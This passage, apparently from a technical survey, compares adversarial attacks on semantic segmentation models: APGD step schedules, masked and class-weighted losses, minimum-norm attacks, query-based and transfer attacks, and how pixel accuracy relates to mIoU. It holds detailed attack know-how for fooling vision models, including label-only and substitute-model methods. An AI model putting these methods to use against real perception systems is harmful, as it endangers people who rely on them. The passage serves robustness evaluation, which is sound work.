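The checkpoints come after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the steps. In a 300-step attack, the first is at step 66, and $\eta$ stays the same there only if at least 50 of those 66 steps raised the loss. The first steps are large enough to move a colour value across its whole permitted range. If every checkpoint halves $\eta$, the last steps have size $\varepsilon/128$.

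Adapting the step size helped modestly on image classifiers. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Average accuracy was 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the fixed-step version that most often did best. Switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to a rescaled margin lowered the average to 48.5%, so the loss mattered more than the step size on these models.

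APGD uses one step size for the whole image. Halmosi and colleagues instead use the Adam optimiser, which divides each colour value's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. They project after every step. They did not run APGD with plain cross-entropy, so their results don't show whether APGD or Adam adapts better.

### When the loss falls although the attack is working

APGD uses the value of the loss in both of its conditions for halving the step size and in choosing where to restart. Masked cross-entropy drops whenever a pixel becomes mislabelled, so it can lead to the wrong decision in all three places.

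Suppose a two-class model labels 1,000 pixels correctly, each with $p_y = 0.6$. One step lowers $p_y$ to 0.45 for 300 pixels, which are now mislabeled, and to 0.55 for the other 700. The masked loss falls from 511 to 418, so APGD counts the step as a failure, although ordinary cross-entropy rises from 511 to 658. If APGD then halves the step size, it may restart from the image before the step and lose all 300 errors.

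Croce and colleagues avoid this by masking only the gradient, so masked cross-entropy sets the direction of each step and ordinary cross-entropy measures progress. The two losses can also disagree. In the earlier two-pixel image, with margins $-3-2\delta$ and $0.5+\delta$, following the masked gradient correctly lowers $\delta$ from 0, and both pixels are wrong once $\delta$ drops below $-0.5$. But ordinary cross-entropy falls from 3.52 at $\delta = 0$ to 2.70 at $\delta = -0.6$, so APGD would record $\delta = 0$ as its best point and return it, with one pixel wrong instead of two. Masked cross-entropy does well in practice, especially at large budgets, so this conflict probably changes the outcome of few real attacks.

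### Starting with a larger budget

In early experiments, Croce and colleagues found that the search sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. A larger budget still brought accuracy down to zero, which told them that the gradients were informative. They therefore begin each attack with a budget that is too large and then reduce it, a scheme they take from Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, a paper on $l_1$ attacks against classifiers. They divide 300 steps in the ratio 3:3:4. For a budget of 8/255, the stages are:

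1. Run APGD for 90 steps with a budget of 16/255.
2. Cut every change off at 12 levels, and run 90 steps with a budget of 12/255.
3. Cut every change off at 8 levels, and run 120 steps with the real budget.

They compared radius reduction with 300 steps at the real budget, and with three random starts of 100 steps each. On the only model tested, their adversarially trained UPerNet for Pascal VOC, radius reduction gave the lowest accuracy for almost every loss at 8/255 and 12/255, with large gains at 12/255, even though it spent only 120 steps at the real budget and each alternative spent 300.

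They don't explain why the search gets stuck, but it may be because confidently correct pixels have almost no cross-entropy gradient, as the earlier sections showed. A pixel with $p_y = 0.999$ barely affects a step, but a perturbation of twice the permitted size may bring it near its decision boundary, where its gradient is hundreds of times larger. After the perturbation is cut back to the permitted size, the pixel may still be close enough to the boundary to affect later steps. The scheme could also make the attack worse by leading the search towards pixels that no perturbation of the permitted size can flip.

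### More steps or more starts?

Croce and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 50 to 500. Accuracy fell substantially up to 300 steps, but going from 300 to 500 lowered it by only about 0.1 points at 8/255 and 12/255. Their search had almost stopped improving by then, but the true maximum could still be much higher. In the classifier experiments, fixed-step PGD also levelled off well before the end of its 1,000 steps, yet APGD reached higher losses.

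Random starts seem to matter little on average. Over three repetitions of the whole evaluation, the standard deviation of the accuracy remaining after the attack was at most 0.4 points for each loss. But each accuracy is an average over 1,449 images. If the images vary independently, this result is compatible with a standard deviation of about 15 points on a single image ($0.4 \times \sqrt{1449}$). An attacker who kept the best of several starts for each image could then reduce accuracy much further.

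Rony and colleagues found that whether to spend a fixed number of steps on one long run or several short ones depends on the task. They measured the perturbation PGD needed to mislabel 99% of the pixels, using either one run of 40 steps or four runs of 10 at each perturbation bound they tried. On Pascal VOC, with DeepLabV3+ and cross-entropy, the short runs needed a median of 25 levels and the long run needed 80. On Cityscapes, with the same architecture and a rescaled margin loss, the long run needed 18 levels, while the short runs failed on most images. Cityscapes images are much larger, and ten steps may be too few to change the labels of two million pixels.

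### The same losses under two searches

Croce and colleagues reported that their losses far outperformed SegPGD and CosPGD, but they ran those two attacks with fixed-step PGD and their own losses with APGD and radius reduction. Matyasko and colleagues later ran all the losses with APGD, radius reduction, 300 steps and one random start. Both teams attacked what appears to be the same adversarially trained UPerNet for Pascal VOC, with 92.7% accuracy on clean images. The table gives the percentage of pixels that stayed correct in each paper, with the earlier paper first.

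| Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0 / 88.8 | 77.8 / 73.1 | 56.6 / 34.6 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 / 88.7 | 74.2 / 73.0 | 45.3 / 35.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7 / 88.7 | 73.9 / 74.0 | 38.6 / 38.4 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 89.2 | 74.0 / 73.8 | 31.5 / 31.5 |

The last two rows are a control. The search used for them was the same in both papers, and the results differ by at most 0.2 points, so differences in models, images or scoring can hardly explain the large changes in the first two rows.

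At 12/255, SegPGD trailed masked cross-entropy by 13.8 points in the earlier table and by 4.4 in the later one, so about two thirds of the earlier deficit came from the search. For CosPGD the gap shrank by 88%, from 25.1 points to 3.1, but the search may not account for all of this reduction, because the earlier implementation also seems to have used a different formula for the cosine. Jensen–Shannon was ahead of both SegPGD and CosPGD at 12/255 in the earlier table and is behind both in the later one.

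A better search does not make up for using plain cross-entropy. With APGD and radius reduction, plain cross-entropy still left 53.1% of pixels correct at 12/255, 21.6 points more than masked cross-entropy did with the same search. At 4/255, neither the loss nor the search makes much difference on this model.

The benefit of the search also varies between models. At 12/255 on ADE20K, SegPGD improved from 17.4% to 10.4% on Segmenter but hardly changed on UPerNet.

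The tables also don't show which part of the search helps, because the older attacks gained adaptive steps, momentum, restarts from the best point and radius reduction together. The fixed-step baseline may also have been poorly tuned where it did worst. Croce and colleagues searched for good step sizes at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to the other budgets. At 12/255 they used 0.006, about an eighth of the budget, whereas the fixed step that most often did best in the classifier experiments was a quarter of the budget. A larger step might have closed some of the gap without APGD.

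### Keeping the perturbation with the most wrong pixels

Counting the mislabeled pixels at every step takes almost no extra computation, because the attack already runs the model to compute its loss. The perturbation with the highest count always mislabels at least as many pixels as the last perturbation or the one with the highest loss from the same steps.

Published attacks use the count to varying degrees:

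- APGD, as Croce and Hein describe it, returns the image with the highest loss.
- For their runs of SegPGD and CosPGD, Croce and colleagues also kept the step with the highest loss. They use accuracy to choose among the finished runs of the three attacks in their ensemble, SEA. That gives three candidates per image, although the three final stages together visit 360 perturbations within the budget.
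- Halmosi and colleagues likewise choose among ten finished attacks by pixel accuracy when that is the measure of interest.
- Dense Adversary Generation uses the count to decide when to stop. According to Rony and colleagues, its released code stops at 99% wrong pixels, not at 100% as published.

Matyasko and colleagues say they use APGD but describe no other rule for selecting the perturbation. Selecting it by the number of mislabeled pixels could matter particularly for their attack and for SegPGD, because both change the loss during the run.

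APGD could also use the count of wrong pixels instead of the loss in its conditions for halving the step size. The count can show gradual progress on a crop of 223,729 pixels, but it would be useless on a classifier, where the single label is either right or wrong. An attacker would still have to test whether restarting from the perturbation with the highest count helps, because many of its wrong pixels may be only just past their decision boundaries.

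### Fixing the damage and shrinking the perturbation

ALMA prox, the attack of Rony and colleagues, fixes the share of wrong pixels at 99% and minimises the $l_\infty$ norm instead. Each pixel has a constraint based on its margin, divided by the gap between its largest and third-largest logits:

$$d = \frac{u_y - \max_{k \neq y} u_k}{u_{(1)} - u_{(3)}}$$

A correct pixel has a positive $d$ and a wrong one a negative $d$. The division makes $d$ independent of the overall scale of the logits. The attack adds up a penalty for each pixel,

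$$P(d) = \begin{cases} \mu d + \mu\rho d^2 + \tfrac16 \rho^2 d^3 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu d}{1 - \max(1,\rho)\, d} & \text{if } d < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ and $\rho$ are positive numbers that belong to that pixel. The slope at the boundary is $\mu$ from either side. At the starting values, $\mu = 1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, it is 1.01 at $d = 0.5$ and 0.44 at $d = -0.5$, so a wrong pixel counts for less the further it is past the boundary. This resembles the smooth pixel weights of the previous sections. But $\mu$ also changes from step to step, growing at pixels that stay correct, so the weights reflect how long a pixel has resisted.

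The search directly uses the number of wrong pixels to adjust a factor that multiplies all the constraints. If fewer than 99% of pixels are wrong after a step, the attack raises the factor by about 2%, up to a limit, which strengthens the penalties relative to the size of the perturbation. Otherwise it lowers the factor by about 2%.

Shrinking the perturbation needs a separate step, because the $l_\infty$ norm depends only on the largest change and is not differentiable everywhere. The attack first takes a gradient step on the penalties. It then replaces the resulting $\delta$ with the valid perturbation $v$ that minimises

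$$\tfrac12 \|v - \delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|v\|_\infty$$

This is the proximal step that gives the attack its name. For any cap on the changes, the best $v$ is $\delta$ cut off at that cap, so the attack only has to find the cap. In the simplest case, the cap is the value at which the total amount cut off equals $\lambda$. If the changes are 0.5, 0.3 and $-0.1$ and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the cap is 0.25, which cuts 0.25 from the first change and 0.05 from the second. The full attack also weights each colour value by the recent size of its gradient. It finds the cap by ternary search, which discards a third of the remaining interval in each round and takes at most 29 rounds.

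The table gives the median perturbation, in colour levels, that mislabelled 99% of an image's pixels. Rony and colleagues adapted FMN and PDPGD, two minimum-norm attacks on classifiers, to segmentation. The last two columns are for DeepLabV3 models trained with DDC-AT.

| Attack | VOC, DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | VOC, DDC-AT | Cityscapes, DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
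| FMN | 0.46 | 1.97 | 1.28 | 37.54 |
| PDPGD | 0.73 | 1.06 | 3.53 | 43.61 |
| Dense Adversary Generation | 5.69 | 6.30 | 12.05 | 16.99 |

An attack's median perturbation can be small even when the attack fails on some images. On the standard Pascal VOC model, FMN's perturbations average 38 levels, because a failed image counts as 255, while those of ALMA prox average 0.34. On the standard Cityscapes model, ALMA prox succeeded on every image with less than 0.55 levels. However, Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they tested produces a valid 8-bit image.

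A minimum-norm attack can also be included in a fixed-budget comparison. Halmosi and colleagues do this by shrinking any perturbation that exceeds 8/255 down to that limit. The result is valid, but the attack optimized it for a different objective. If an image needs 20/255 to reach 99%, shrinking the best perturbation of that size may not produce the best one at 8/255.

Croce and colleagues compared the attacks by ALMA prox's criterion instead. On 160 Pascal VOC images, they measured how often each attack failed to mislabel 99% of an image's pixels at a given budget. On a standard UPerNet, ALMA prox, APGD with masked cross-entropy and SEA performed similarly, with SEA slightly ahead at most budgets. On the adversarially trained version, ALMA prox still failed on 77% of the images at a budget of 32/255, while APGD failed on none.

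APGD needed 300 steps for this and ALMA prox 500, but this comparison holds only for a single budget, because one run of ALMA prox gives a result for every budget, whereas APGD must be rerun for each. The large difference on the adversarially trained model may also be partly due to settings. Croce and colleagues used the default values of ALMA prox, whose step size begins at 0.001, a quarter of a colour level. That suits models that fail under perturbations of less than one level, but Croce and colleagues did not report a run with larger steps.

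## What can an attacker do without gradients?

The attacks in the earlier sections all backpropagate through the model, so the attacker must have its parameters. An attacker who can only submit images to the model must rely on its outputs. If the model returns class probabilities, the attacker can compute cross-entropy or another attack loss and estimate its gradient from many queries. If it returns only labels, the attacker cannot compute these losses but can count the changed pixel labels and search for a perturbation that changes more. An attacker who cannot query the model can only attack a substitute model and hope the perturbation also works on the target.

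### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

The simplest way to estimate the gradient is to raise and lower each colour value slightly and record how the loss changes. This takes two queries per colour value, or more than 1.3 million for a single step on a 473 by 473 crop. Qu and colleagues instead change all the colour values at once, in a random direction. Their attack, projected bandit gradient descent, is named after bandit problems in optimisation theory, in which a learner sees only the value of a function at the points it tries.

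1. Draw a random direction $u$ of length 1, with one component for each of the $D$ colour values.
2. Query the model at $x + \delta + \gamma u$ and at $x + \delta - \gamma u$, where $\gamma$ is a small distance, and compute the attack loss $L$ for each from the returned probabilities.
3. Estimate the gradient as

$$\tilde g = \frac{D}{2\gamma}\big[L(\delta + \gamma u) - L(\delta - \gamma u)\big]\,u$$

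4. Add $\alpha \tilde g$ to the perturbation and project back to the budget.

An older estimator, $\frac{D}{\gamma} L(\delta + \gamma u)\,u$, needs only one query, but it multiplies the whole loss by the large factor $D/\gamma$ rather than only the change in loss. If the loss is about 1,000 and differs by 1 between the two-query estimator's probes, the one-query estimate is about 2,000 times as long, and almost all of the extra length is noise.

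With an $l_2$ budget, the average of $\tilde g$ over all directions is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which averages $L$ over a ball of radius $\gamma$ around $\delta$. But if the loss is nearly linear around $\delta$, a typical single estimate for the 473 by 473 crop is about 800 times as long as the true gradient and almost perpendicular to it. The average of 15,000 estimates at the same point would still be more than 80 degrees from the gradient. An attacker who used that direction with an $l_2$ budget of 10 would raise a linear loss only about as much as an attacker with full access and a budget of 1.5.

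The measured gap is somewhat larger. Qu and colleagues ran 15,000 rounds by default, which takes 30,000 queries per image. The version with certified-radius weights also queries eight noisy copies every 16 rounds, bringing the total to 37,500. The table compares this version with a full-access attack that uses the same weights, apparently for PSPNet on Pascal VOC, and gives the percentage of pixels that stayed correctly labeled.

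| Access | $l_2$ budget 5 | $l_2$ budget 10 | $l_2$ budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 17.9 | 13.7 | 10.4 |
| Probabilities only | 61.7 | 52.9 | 45.5 |

With a budget of 10, the two-query black-box attack left 52.9% of pixels correctly labeled, while ordinary PGD, which uses gradients, left only 39.7% correct with a budget of 1.5. The two-query attack still did much better than the one-query estimator, which left 76.9% correct with a budget of 10, and natural evolution strategies, an established black-box method, which left 77.4%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the two-query attack from 52.9% to 71.5%.

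### The regret theorem

Qu and colleagues also prove a bound on the attack's regret, which compares its losses over $T$ rounds with the loss of the best fixed perturbation:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[L(\delta^{(t)})\big] - \max_{\delta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\delta) \;\le\; D^{3/2}\, C \sqrt{T}$$

(Their formula has the number of pixels in place of $D$.) The theorem assumes that the loss is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that changing the perturbation by some length changes the loss by at most $C$ times that length. It also assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The bound divided by $T$ shrinks towards zero, so they conclude that the perturbation becomes optimal as the number of rounds grows.

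The conclusion does not follow from the bound as written. No perturbation has a higher loss than the maximum, so $R(T)$ is never positive, and the inequality holds even for an attack that leaves the image unchanged. A useful theorem would limit the shortfall, $-R(T)$, and should assume a concave loss, because gradient ascent on a concave function cannot get stuck at a lower peak. Convexity suits minimising a loss, but the attacker wants to maximise it.

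The earlier three-pixel image is a counterexample because its summed cross-entropy is both convex and Lipschitz. An attacker who starts at $\delta = -0.5$ climbs to $-1$, where the loss is 2.63. The maximum loss is 8.25, at $\delta = 1$, and the attacker remains 5.62 below it in every later round. But two pixels are wrong at $\delta = -1$ and only one is wrong at $\delta = 1$, so even a corrected theorem that guaranteed a high loss would not guarantee many wrong pixels.

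Neural networks meet only one of the two assumptions. A network of linear layers and ReLUs is Lipschitz, though $C$ may be very large. Its cross-entropy is generally neither convex nor concave in the colour values. Qu and colleagues acknowledge assuming convexity because non-convex problems are hard to analyse.

Even if the loss were concave, the theorem would be useless in practice. For the 473 by 473 crop, the bound on the average shortfall after 15,000 rounds is about 4.5 million times $C$. Any two perturbations within an $l_2$ budget of 10 are at most 20 apart, so their losses can differ by at most $20C$. The bound would fall below that only after about 760 trillion rounds. The theorem also sets $\gamma$ to $D^{3/2}/(6\sqrt{T})$, which is about 750,000 here. Turning the entire crop from black to white is a change of length 819, so the experiments must have used a far smaller $\gamma$.

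### Searching the count with labels alone

The two-query formula uses only values of $L$, so an attacker could replace the loss with the wrong-pixel count. The pixel in the earlier example becomes wrong when $\delta$ exceeds 1/2. At $\delta = 0.49$ the count has zero slope, but probes at 0.44 and 0.54 give one correct and one wrong label, so the formula correctly estimates a positive slope. At $\delta = 0$, probes of the same size both give the correct label, so the estimate is zero. Label-only attacks therefore need probes large enough to flip some labels.

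*SegPAR*, which aims to change as many labels as possible, has an $l_0$ budget. This limits how many pixels it may alter but not by how much, so it makes drastic changes to a small number of them. A small neural network, the policy, proposes the changes, and the attack trains it during the search:

1. Query the unperturbed image and record which pixels receive each class.
2. For each class, crop the smallest rectangle that contains all its pixels and pass the crop to the policy.
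3. Let the policy choose pixels of that class to change, and set each of their three colour values to either 0 or 255.
4. Query the perturbed image and give the policy a reward for each class, based on how many more of its pixels now have a changed label.
5. Update the policy so that changes with high rewards become more likely, and remember the best image.
6. When the reward stops improving, keep the best image, reset the policy and continue from there.

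Step 5 of the attack still uses gradients, but only those of the attacker's own policy. The search treats classes separately because RFPAR, an earlier attack that searches the whole image at once, tends to use its queries on a few easy regions.

The reward also differs from RFPAR's. Suppose a new set of changes moves 100 pixels away from their original label, returns 80 to their original label, and moves 50 from one changed label to another. RFPAR's reward counts all 230 changes. The reward in *SegPAR* counts the 100 as gains and the 80 as losses and ignores the other 50, for a net gain of 20. Over the search, these net gains add up to the total number of changed labels, so the total reward is proportional to the objective.

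The experiments used 100 images from each dataset, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image and a target of changing about 5% of the pixels. The results are mIoU scores, not the share of changed labels. The last two columns of the table are for the SegPAR attack, and DDC-AT is the adversarial training method from the earlier sections.

| Dataset and model | No attack | RFPAR | SegPAR | Pixels changed | Queries |
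|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PSPNet | 79.3% | 15.3% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 919 |
| Cityscapes, SegFormer | 80.2% | 56.6% | 34.1% | 4.0% | 960 |
| Cityscapes, SETR | 78.0% | 52.7% | 48.1% | 3.9% | 940 |
| Pascal VOC, PSPNet | 86.0% | 52.9% | 24.0% | 2.3% | 679 |
| Pascal VOC, PSPNet, DDC-AT | 83.5% | 57.8% | 38.2% | 2.6% | 810 |

In the experiments of Qu and colleagues, SegPAR needed only about a fortieth as many queries as the $l_2$ attack. This does not mean that labels are more useful than probabilities, because the two attacks change the image differently. SegPAR turns each pixel it changes into one of eight extreme colours, such as pure red or white, so its perturbation probably looks like visible specks, while the $l_2$ attack spreads its changes over the whole image. The transformers SegFormer and SETR resisted both attacks better than PSPNet did.

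An exact reward did not always strengthen the attack. When *SegPAR* gave RFPAR the new reward on DeepLabV3, mIoU fell from 46.6% to 27.7% on Pascal VOC but rose from 17.6% to 21.0% on Cityscapes. The proposed explanation is that useful rewards become too rare in a large image. RFPAR also changed fewer Cityscapes pixels with the new reward (3.6% instead of 4.5%), which may explain some of the increase.

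*SegPAR* also reports results competitive with white-box sparse attacks, but the comparison favours the label-only attack, so it is weak evidence of how much an attacker loses without gradients. It counts one query as equal to one gradient step and allows each side 1,000. The white-box attacks had to split their steps among five separate $l_0$ budgets, 200 for each, and they maximised plain cross-entropy, which is a weak loss for segmentation.

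### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who cannot query the target can use a transfer attack, which computes a perturbation on a substitute model and uses it unchanged against the target. The attacker optimizes a loss on the substitute without seeing the loss or the number of wrong pixels on the target. Qu and colleagues set this approach aside because Xie and colleagues' early transfer attacks had lowered pixel accuracy by only 3 to 5 points.

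Later transfer attacks do far more damage, at least between similar models. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) computed perturbations on an FCN and tested them on nine other Cityscapes models. The table gives the percentage mIoU for the FCN and three of the other models.

| Attack | FCN (substitute) | PSPNet | SegFormer | SETR |
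|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.25 | 78.34 | 76.54 | 78.10 |
| PGD | 1.97 | 6.83 | 33.96 | 42.09 |
| SegPGD | 2.02 | 7.98 | 36.65 | 44.73 |
| CosPGD | 2.63 | 10.40 | 35.30 | 42.79 |
| PGD with momentum | 2.40 | 5.39 | 27.81 | 38.75 |
| BMAT | 1.75 | 4.44 | 26.58 | 38.35 |

The perturbations transfer well to PSPNet, a convolutional network like the FCN, and much less well to the two transformers. On the FCN, all five attacks leave an mIoU below 3%, but on SegFormer their results differ by ten points. An attacker therefore learns little from success on the substitute about which perturbation to use on the target. Plain PGD transfers slightly better than SegPGD and CosPGD to all three targets, although those two are designed to make better use of the loss.

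Momentum adds a running average of earlier gradients to each step. BMAT, Liu and colleagues' attack, builds on momentum. It also briefly trains the substitute to resist the perturbation while the perturbation adapts, and uses feedback from another model to choose where the final attack starts. When the attack transfers from the FCN to SegFormer, momentum alone accounts for about five sixths of BMAT's lead over PGD. BMAT's own changes matter more from SegFormer to the FCN, where PGD leaves 31.4%, momentum 24.1% and BMAT 10.5%.

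A loss that is stronger in the white-box setting can transfer worse. The FCN results do not test this, because neither SegPGD nor CosPGD beats PGD on the FCN itself. In *FSPGD*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) attacked a PSPNet for Pascal VOC at an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and tested the perturbations on a DeepLabV3 with a deeper backbone. CosPGD did best on the PSPNet, with an mIoU of 1.8% against 7.7% for PGD, but worst on the DeepLabV3, with 64.4% against 59.4%. When Liu and colleagues used SegFormer as the substitute, however, CosPGD beat PGD slightly on SegFormer and also on all eight convolutional targets.

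Park and colleagues suggest that losses based on the model's output transfer poorly because they ignore relationships between parts of an image. Their attack, FSPGD, uses features from an intermediate layer of the network, so its loss needs no true labels. The first part of the loss makes the features at each position differ from those of the clean image. The second takes pairs of positions with similar features in the clean image, such as the two wheels of a bicycle, and makes their features differ from each other. The attack starts with the second part and gradually shifts weight to the first. The printed algorithm adds the gradient of these similarities, which would increase them; it should subtract the gradient instead. In the same Pascal VOC test, FSPGD was weaker than CosPGD on the PSPNet, leaving an mIoU of 3.4%, but much stronger than any of the output-based attacks on the DeepLabV3,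 leaving 16.8%.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, still use cross-entropy but compute it on masked copies of the perturbed image. Each copy keeps one random rectangle in each cell of a grid and sets everything else to zero, and each step adds up the cross-entropy over several copies. The masking is meant to stop the substitute from using the context around an object to correct its label, so that the perturbation depends less on how that model combines distant parts of an image. They report that their method raised the success rate of transfer attacks by 8.55% on average over the best earlier methods.

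## Does flipping more pixels also lower mean intersection over union?

Mislabeling more pixels usually lowers mIoU too, but not always. Pixel accuracy weights every pixel equally, while mIoU weights every class equally, however few pixels it has. Suppose a test set has 9,000 road pixels and 1,000 pedestrian pixels. One attack makes the model label 1,000 road pixels as pedestrian, and another makes it label every pedestrian pixel as road.

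| Error | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 road pixels become pedestrian | 90% | 8,000/9,000 = 0.89 | 1,000/2,000 = 0.50 | 0.69 |
| All pedestrians become road | 90% | 9,000/10,000 = 0.90 | 0/1,000 = 0 | 0.45 |

An attacker who makes the model label road as pedestrian needs more than 3,000 wrong pixels to lower mIoU to 0.45. At 3,000, mIoU is still 0.46, although pixel accuracy has dropped to 70%.

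### What one wrong pixel is worth

Let $N_s$ be the number of pixels that belong to class $s$, and $U_s$ the number that belong to it or receive its label. If an attack moves one pixel from its true class $s$ to a wrong class $t$, class $s$ loses a correct pixel and class $t$ gains a false one. With $K$ classes, mIoU falls by

$$\frac{1}{K}\left[\frac{1}{U_s} + \frac{\text{IoU}_t}{U_t + 1}\right]$$

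The first wrong pixel in the example therefore lowers mean IoU by almost the same amount in either direction, because pedestrian IoU falls by about 1/1,000 and road IoU by about 1/9,000 either way. The gap grows as errors accumulate. Each further pedestrian pixel labeled as road still lowers pedestrian IoU by 1/1,000, while each further road pixel labeled as pedestrian lowers it by less than the one before, because the denominator keeps growing.

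### A bound that splits into images

Researchers usually add up each class's correct and wrong pixels over the whole test set before computing its IoU, so the effect of a wrong pixel depends on the attack's results on every other image. Falsely labelling 1,000 pixels as pedestrian halves the pedestrian IoU if 1,000 pedestrian pixels are still correct and the class has no other errors, but doesn't change it if no pedestrian pixel is correct in any image, because the IoU is already zero. Croce and colleagues therefore regard optimising mIoU directly as intractable, and minimise an upper bound on it.

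Suppose the model labels $c_s$ pixels of class $s$ correctly and gives that label to $f_s$ pixels of other classes, so that $U_s = N_s + f_s$. Dropping $f_s$ makes the denominator smaller, so

$$\text{IoU}_s = \frac{c_s}{N_s + f_s} \;\le\; \frac{c_s}{N_s}$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy on that class alone. Averaging over classes, and writing $c_{s,i}$ for the correct pixels of class $s$ in image $i$, gives

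$$\text{mIoU} \;\le\; \sum_{i}\left(\sum_{s} \frac{c_{s,i}}{K N_s}\right)$$

An attack cannot change $N_s$, which comes from the true labels, so each image contributes a separate term that the attacker can minimise independently. The bound is called class-balanced accuracy, in which a correct pixel of class $s$ counts for $1/N_s$.

To turn this into an attack loss, Croce and colleagues put the same weight on masked cross-entropy, which ignores pixels that are already wrong:

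$$L_{\text{MCE-Bal}} = \frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big]\,(-\log p_y)$$

They take $N_y$ from the training images, so the attack uses no statistics of the test set. Halmosi and colleagues report that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set, which leaves an average of 1.3% for each of the 20 object classes. If the training images have similar proportions, a pixel of an average object class weighs about 57 times as much as a background pixel. EroSeg's fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3 differ by a factor of only 2.3.

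Lowering the upper bound far enough guarantees a low mIoU, but raising the loss does not guarantee a lower bound, for the same reasons that cross-entropy is an imperfect guide to the number of wrong pixels. The bound can also be loose: in the example, it is 0.94 for the false pedestrians, where the actual mIoU is 0.69, and 0.50 for the missing pedestrians, where the actual mIoU is 0.45. It ignores which wrong label a pixel receives, although a wrong label lowers mIoU most when it assigns the pixel to a small class that the model still segments correctly.

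Class-balanced accuracy caused the same trouble in the Pascal VOC challenge. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was the official measure in 2007, but it let models label too many pixels as objects without a penalty for the false ones. The 2008 challenge replaced it with mIoU.

### Fewer wrong pixels, lower mIoU

Croce and colleagues ran the masked loss with and without the class weights, using the same search and 300 steps in both cases. The table gives pixel accuracy followed by mIoU, in per cent, for two of their adversarially trained models.

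| Model and budget | Masked cross-entropy | With class weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, 4/255 | 89.2 / 65.9 | 90.4 / 67.4 |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, 8/255 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 77.4 / 38.4 |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, 12/255 | 31.5 / 10.3 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, 4/255 | 56.9 / 17.8 | 57.6 / 15.6 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, 8/255 | 36.2 / 8.5 | 37.8 / 5.6 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, 12/255 | 10.5 / 2.2 | 11.7 / 1.3 |

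On Pascal VOC at 12/255, adding class weights to the loss left 17% more pixels correct than the unweighted loss but cut mIoU by about a third. The weighted loss had the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and budget, counting ties. It left more pixels correct than the unweighted loss in 17 of the 18, and in the remaining one both left none correct.

The three exceptions for mIoU are all on Pascal VOC, each at the smallest budget tested for its model. In the first row of the table, the weighted loss is the worst of the five attacks by both measures. The formula for a single wrong pixel suggests that, while most classes still have a high IoU, turning background into a false object lowers mIoU about as much as losing an object pixel. The class weights give background almost no weight, which may explain the exceptions. On ADE20K, mIoU is at most 36.4%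 even without an attack, so false labels lower it less and the weights can help even at the smallest budget. This doesn't explain the exception for the PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, whose mIoU is already at 1% or below under both losses at 2/255.

Matyasko and colleagues also report that their sweep of $q$ lowers mIoU more than the baselines do in aggregate. However, they test the masked loss only without class weights, so their comparison omits the one loss designed for mIoU. An attacker could multiply the Tsallis weight by $1/N_y$ as easily as the masked loss.

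### Choosing among several attacks

Suppose an evaluator has run three attacks on every image and wants the worst result they can produce together. For pixel accuracy, the evaluator simply keeps the attack with the lowest accuracy on each image. For mIoU, the choices interact. The 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC allow $3^{1449}$ combinations, or about $10^{691}$. Croce and colleagues search them greedily:

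1. For every image and attack, record the correct, false and missed pixels of each class.
2. Start with the single attack that has the lowest mIoU on the whole test set, and use it for all images.
3. Go through the images in random order. For each one, switch to another attack if that lowers the mIoU of the whole test set.
4. Repeat step 3 with a new order until a full round brings no improvement, which usually takes five to ten rounds.

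The search uses only arithmetic on the recorded counts, so the model doesn't have to be run again. Every switch lowers mIoU, so the result is at least as strong as the best single attack. The search may miss a better combination that requires switching two images at once.

Picking the attack with the lowest mIoU on each image separately may not give the lowest mIoU over the whole test set. Suppose a test set has two images. The first contains a bird of 50,000 pixels, and the second contains a bird of 500 pixels and 200,000 background pixels. The model labels everything correctly without an attack. On the second image, attack X labels the whole bird as background, while attack Y leaves the bird correctly labeled but labels 5,000 background pixels as bird. X gives the lower mIoU on that image, 0.50 against 0.53. But over the whole test set, the bird IoU is 0.99 with X and 0.91 with Y, and Y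 also lowers the background IoU more. Halmosi and colleagues choose attacks by the score on each image even when they report mIoU over the whole set, so a greedy search for the lowest whole-set mIoU might lower some of their figures.

Selecting between attacks lowers mIoU more than adding class weights to the loss. On the Pascal VOC UPerNet at 8/255, masked cross-entropy alone leaves an mIoU of 40.6% and the Jensen–Shannon loss leaves 41.3%. Greedily combining the two lowers it to 35.2%, compared with 38.4% for the weighted loss, although neither was designed to reduce mIoU. Adding the weighted loss as a third attack lowers mIoU by only another 0.6 points. Combining the first two requires running two full attacks instead of one.

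### Small objects

The two birds also show how little mIoU depends on small objects. Erasing the small bird leaves the bird IoU at 0.99, and erasing the large one leaves it at 0.01. Computing the bird IoU for each image and then averaging gives 0.5 in either case.

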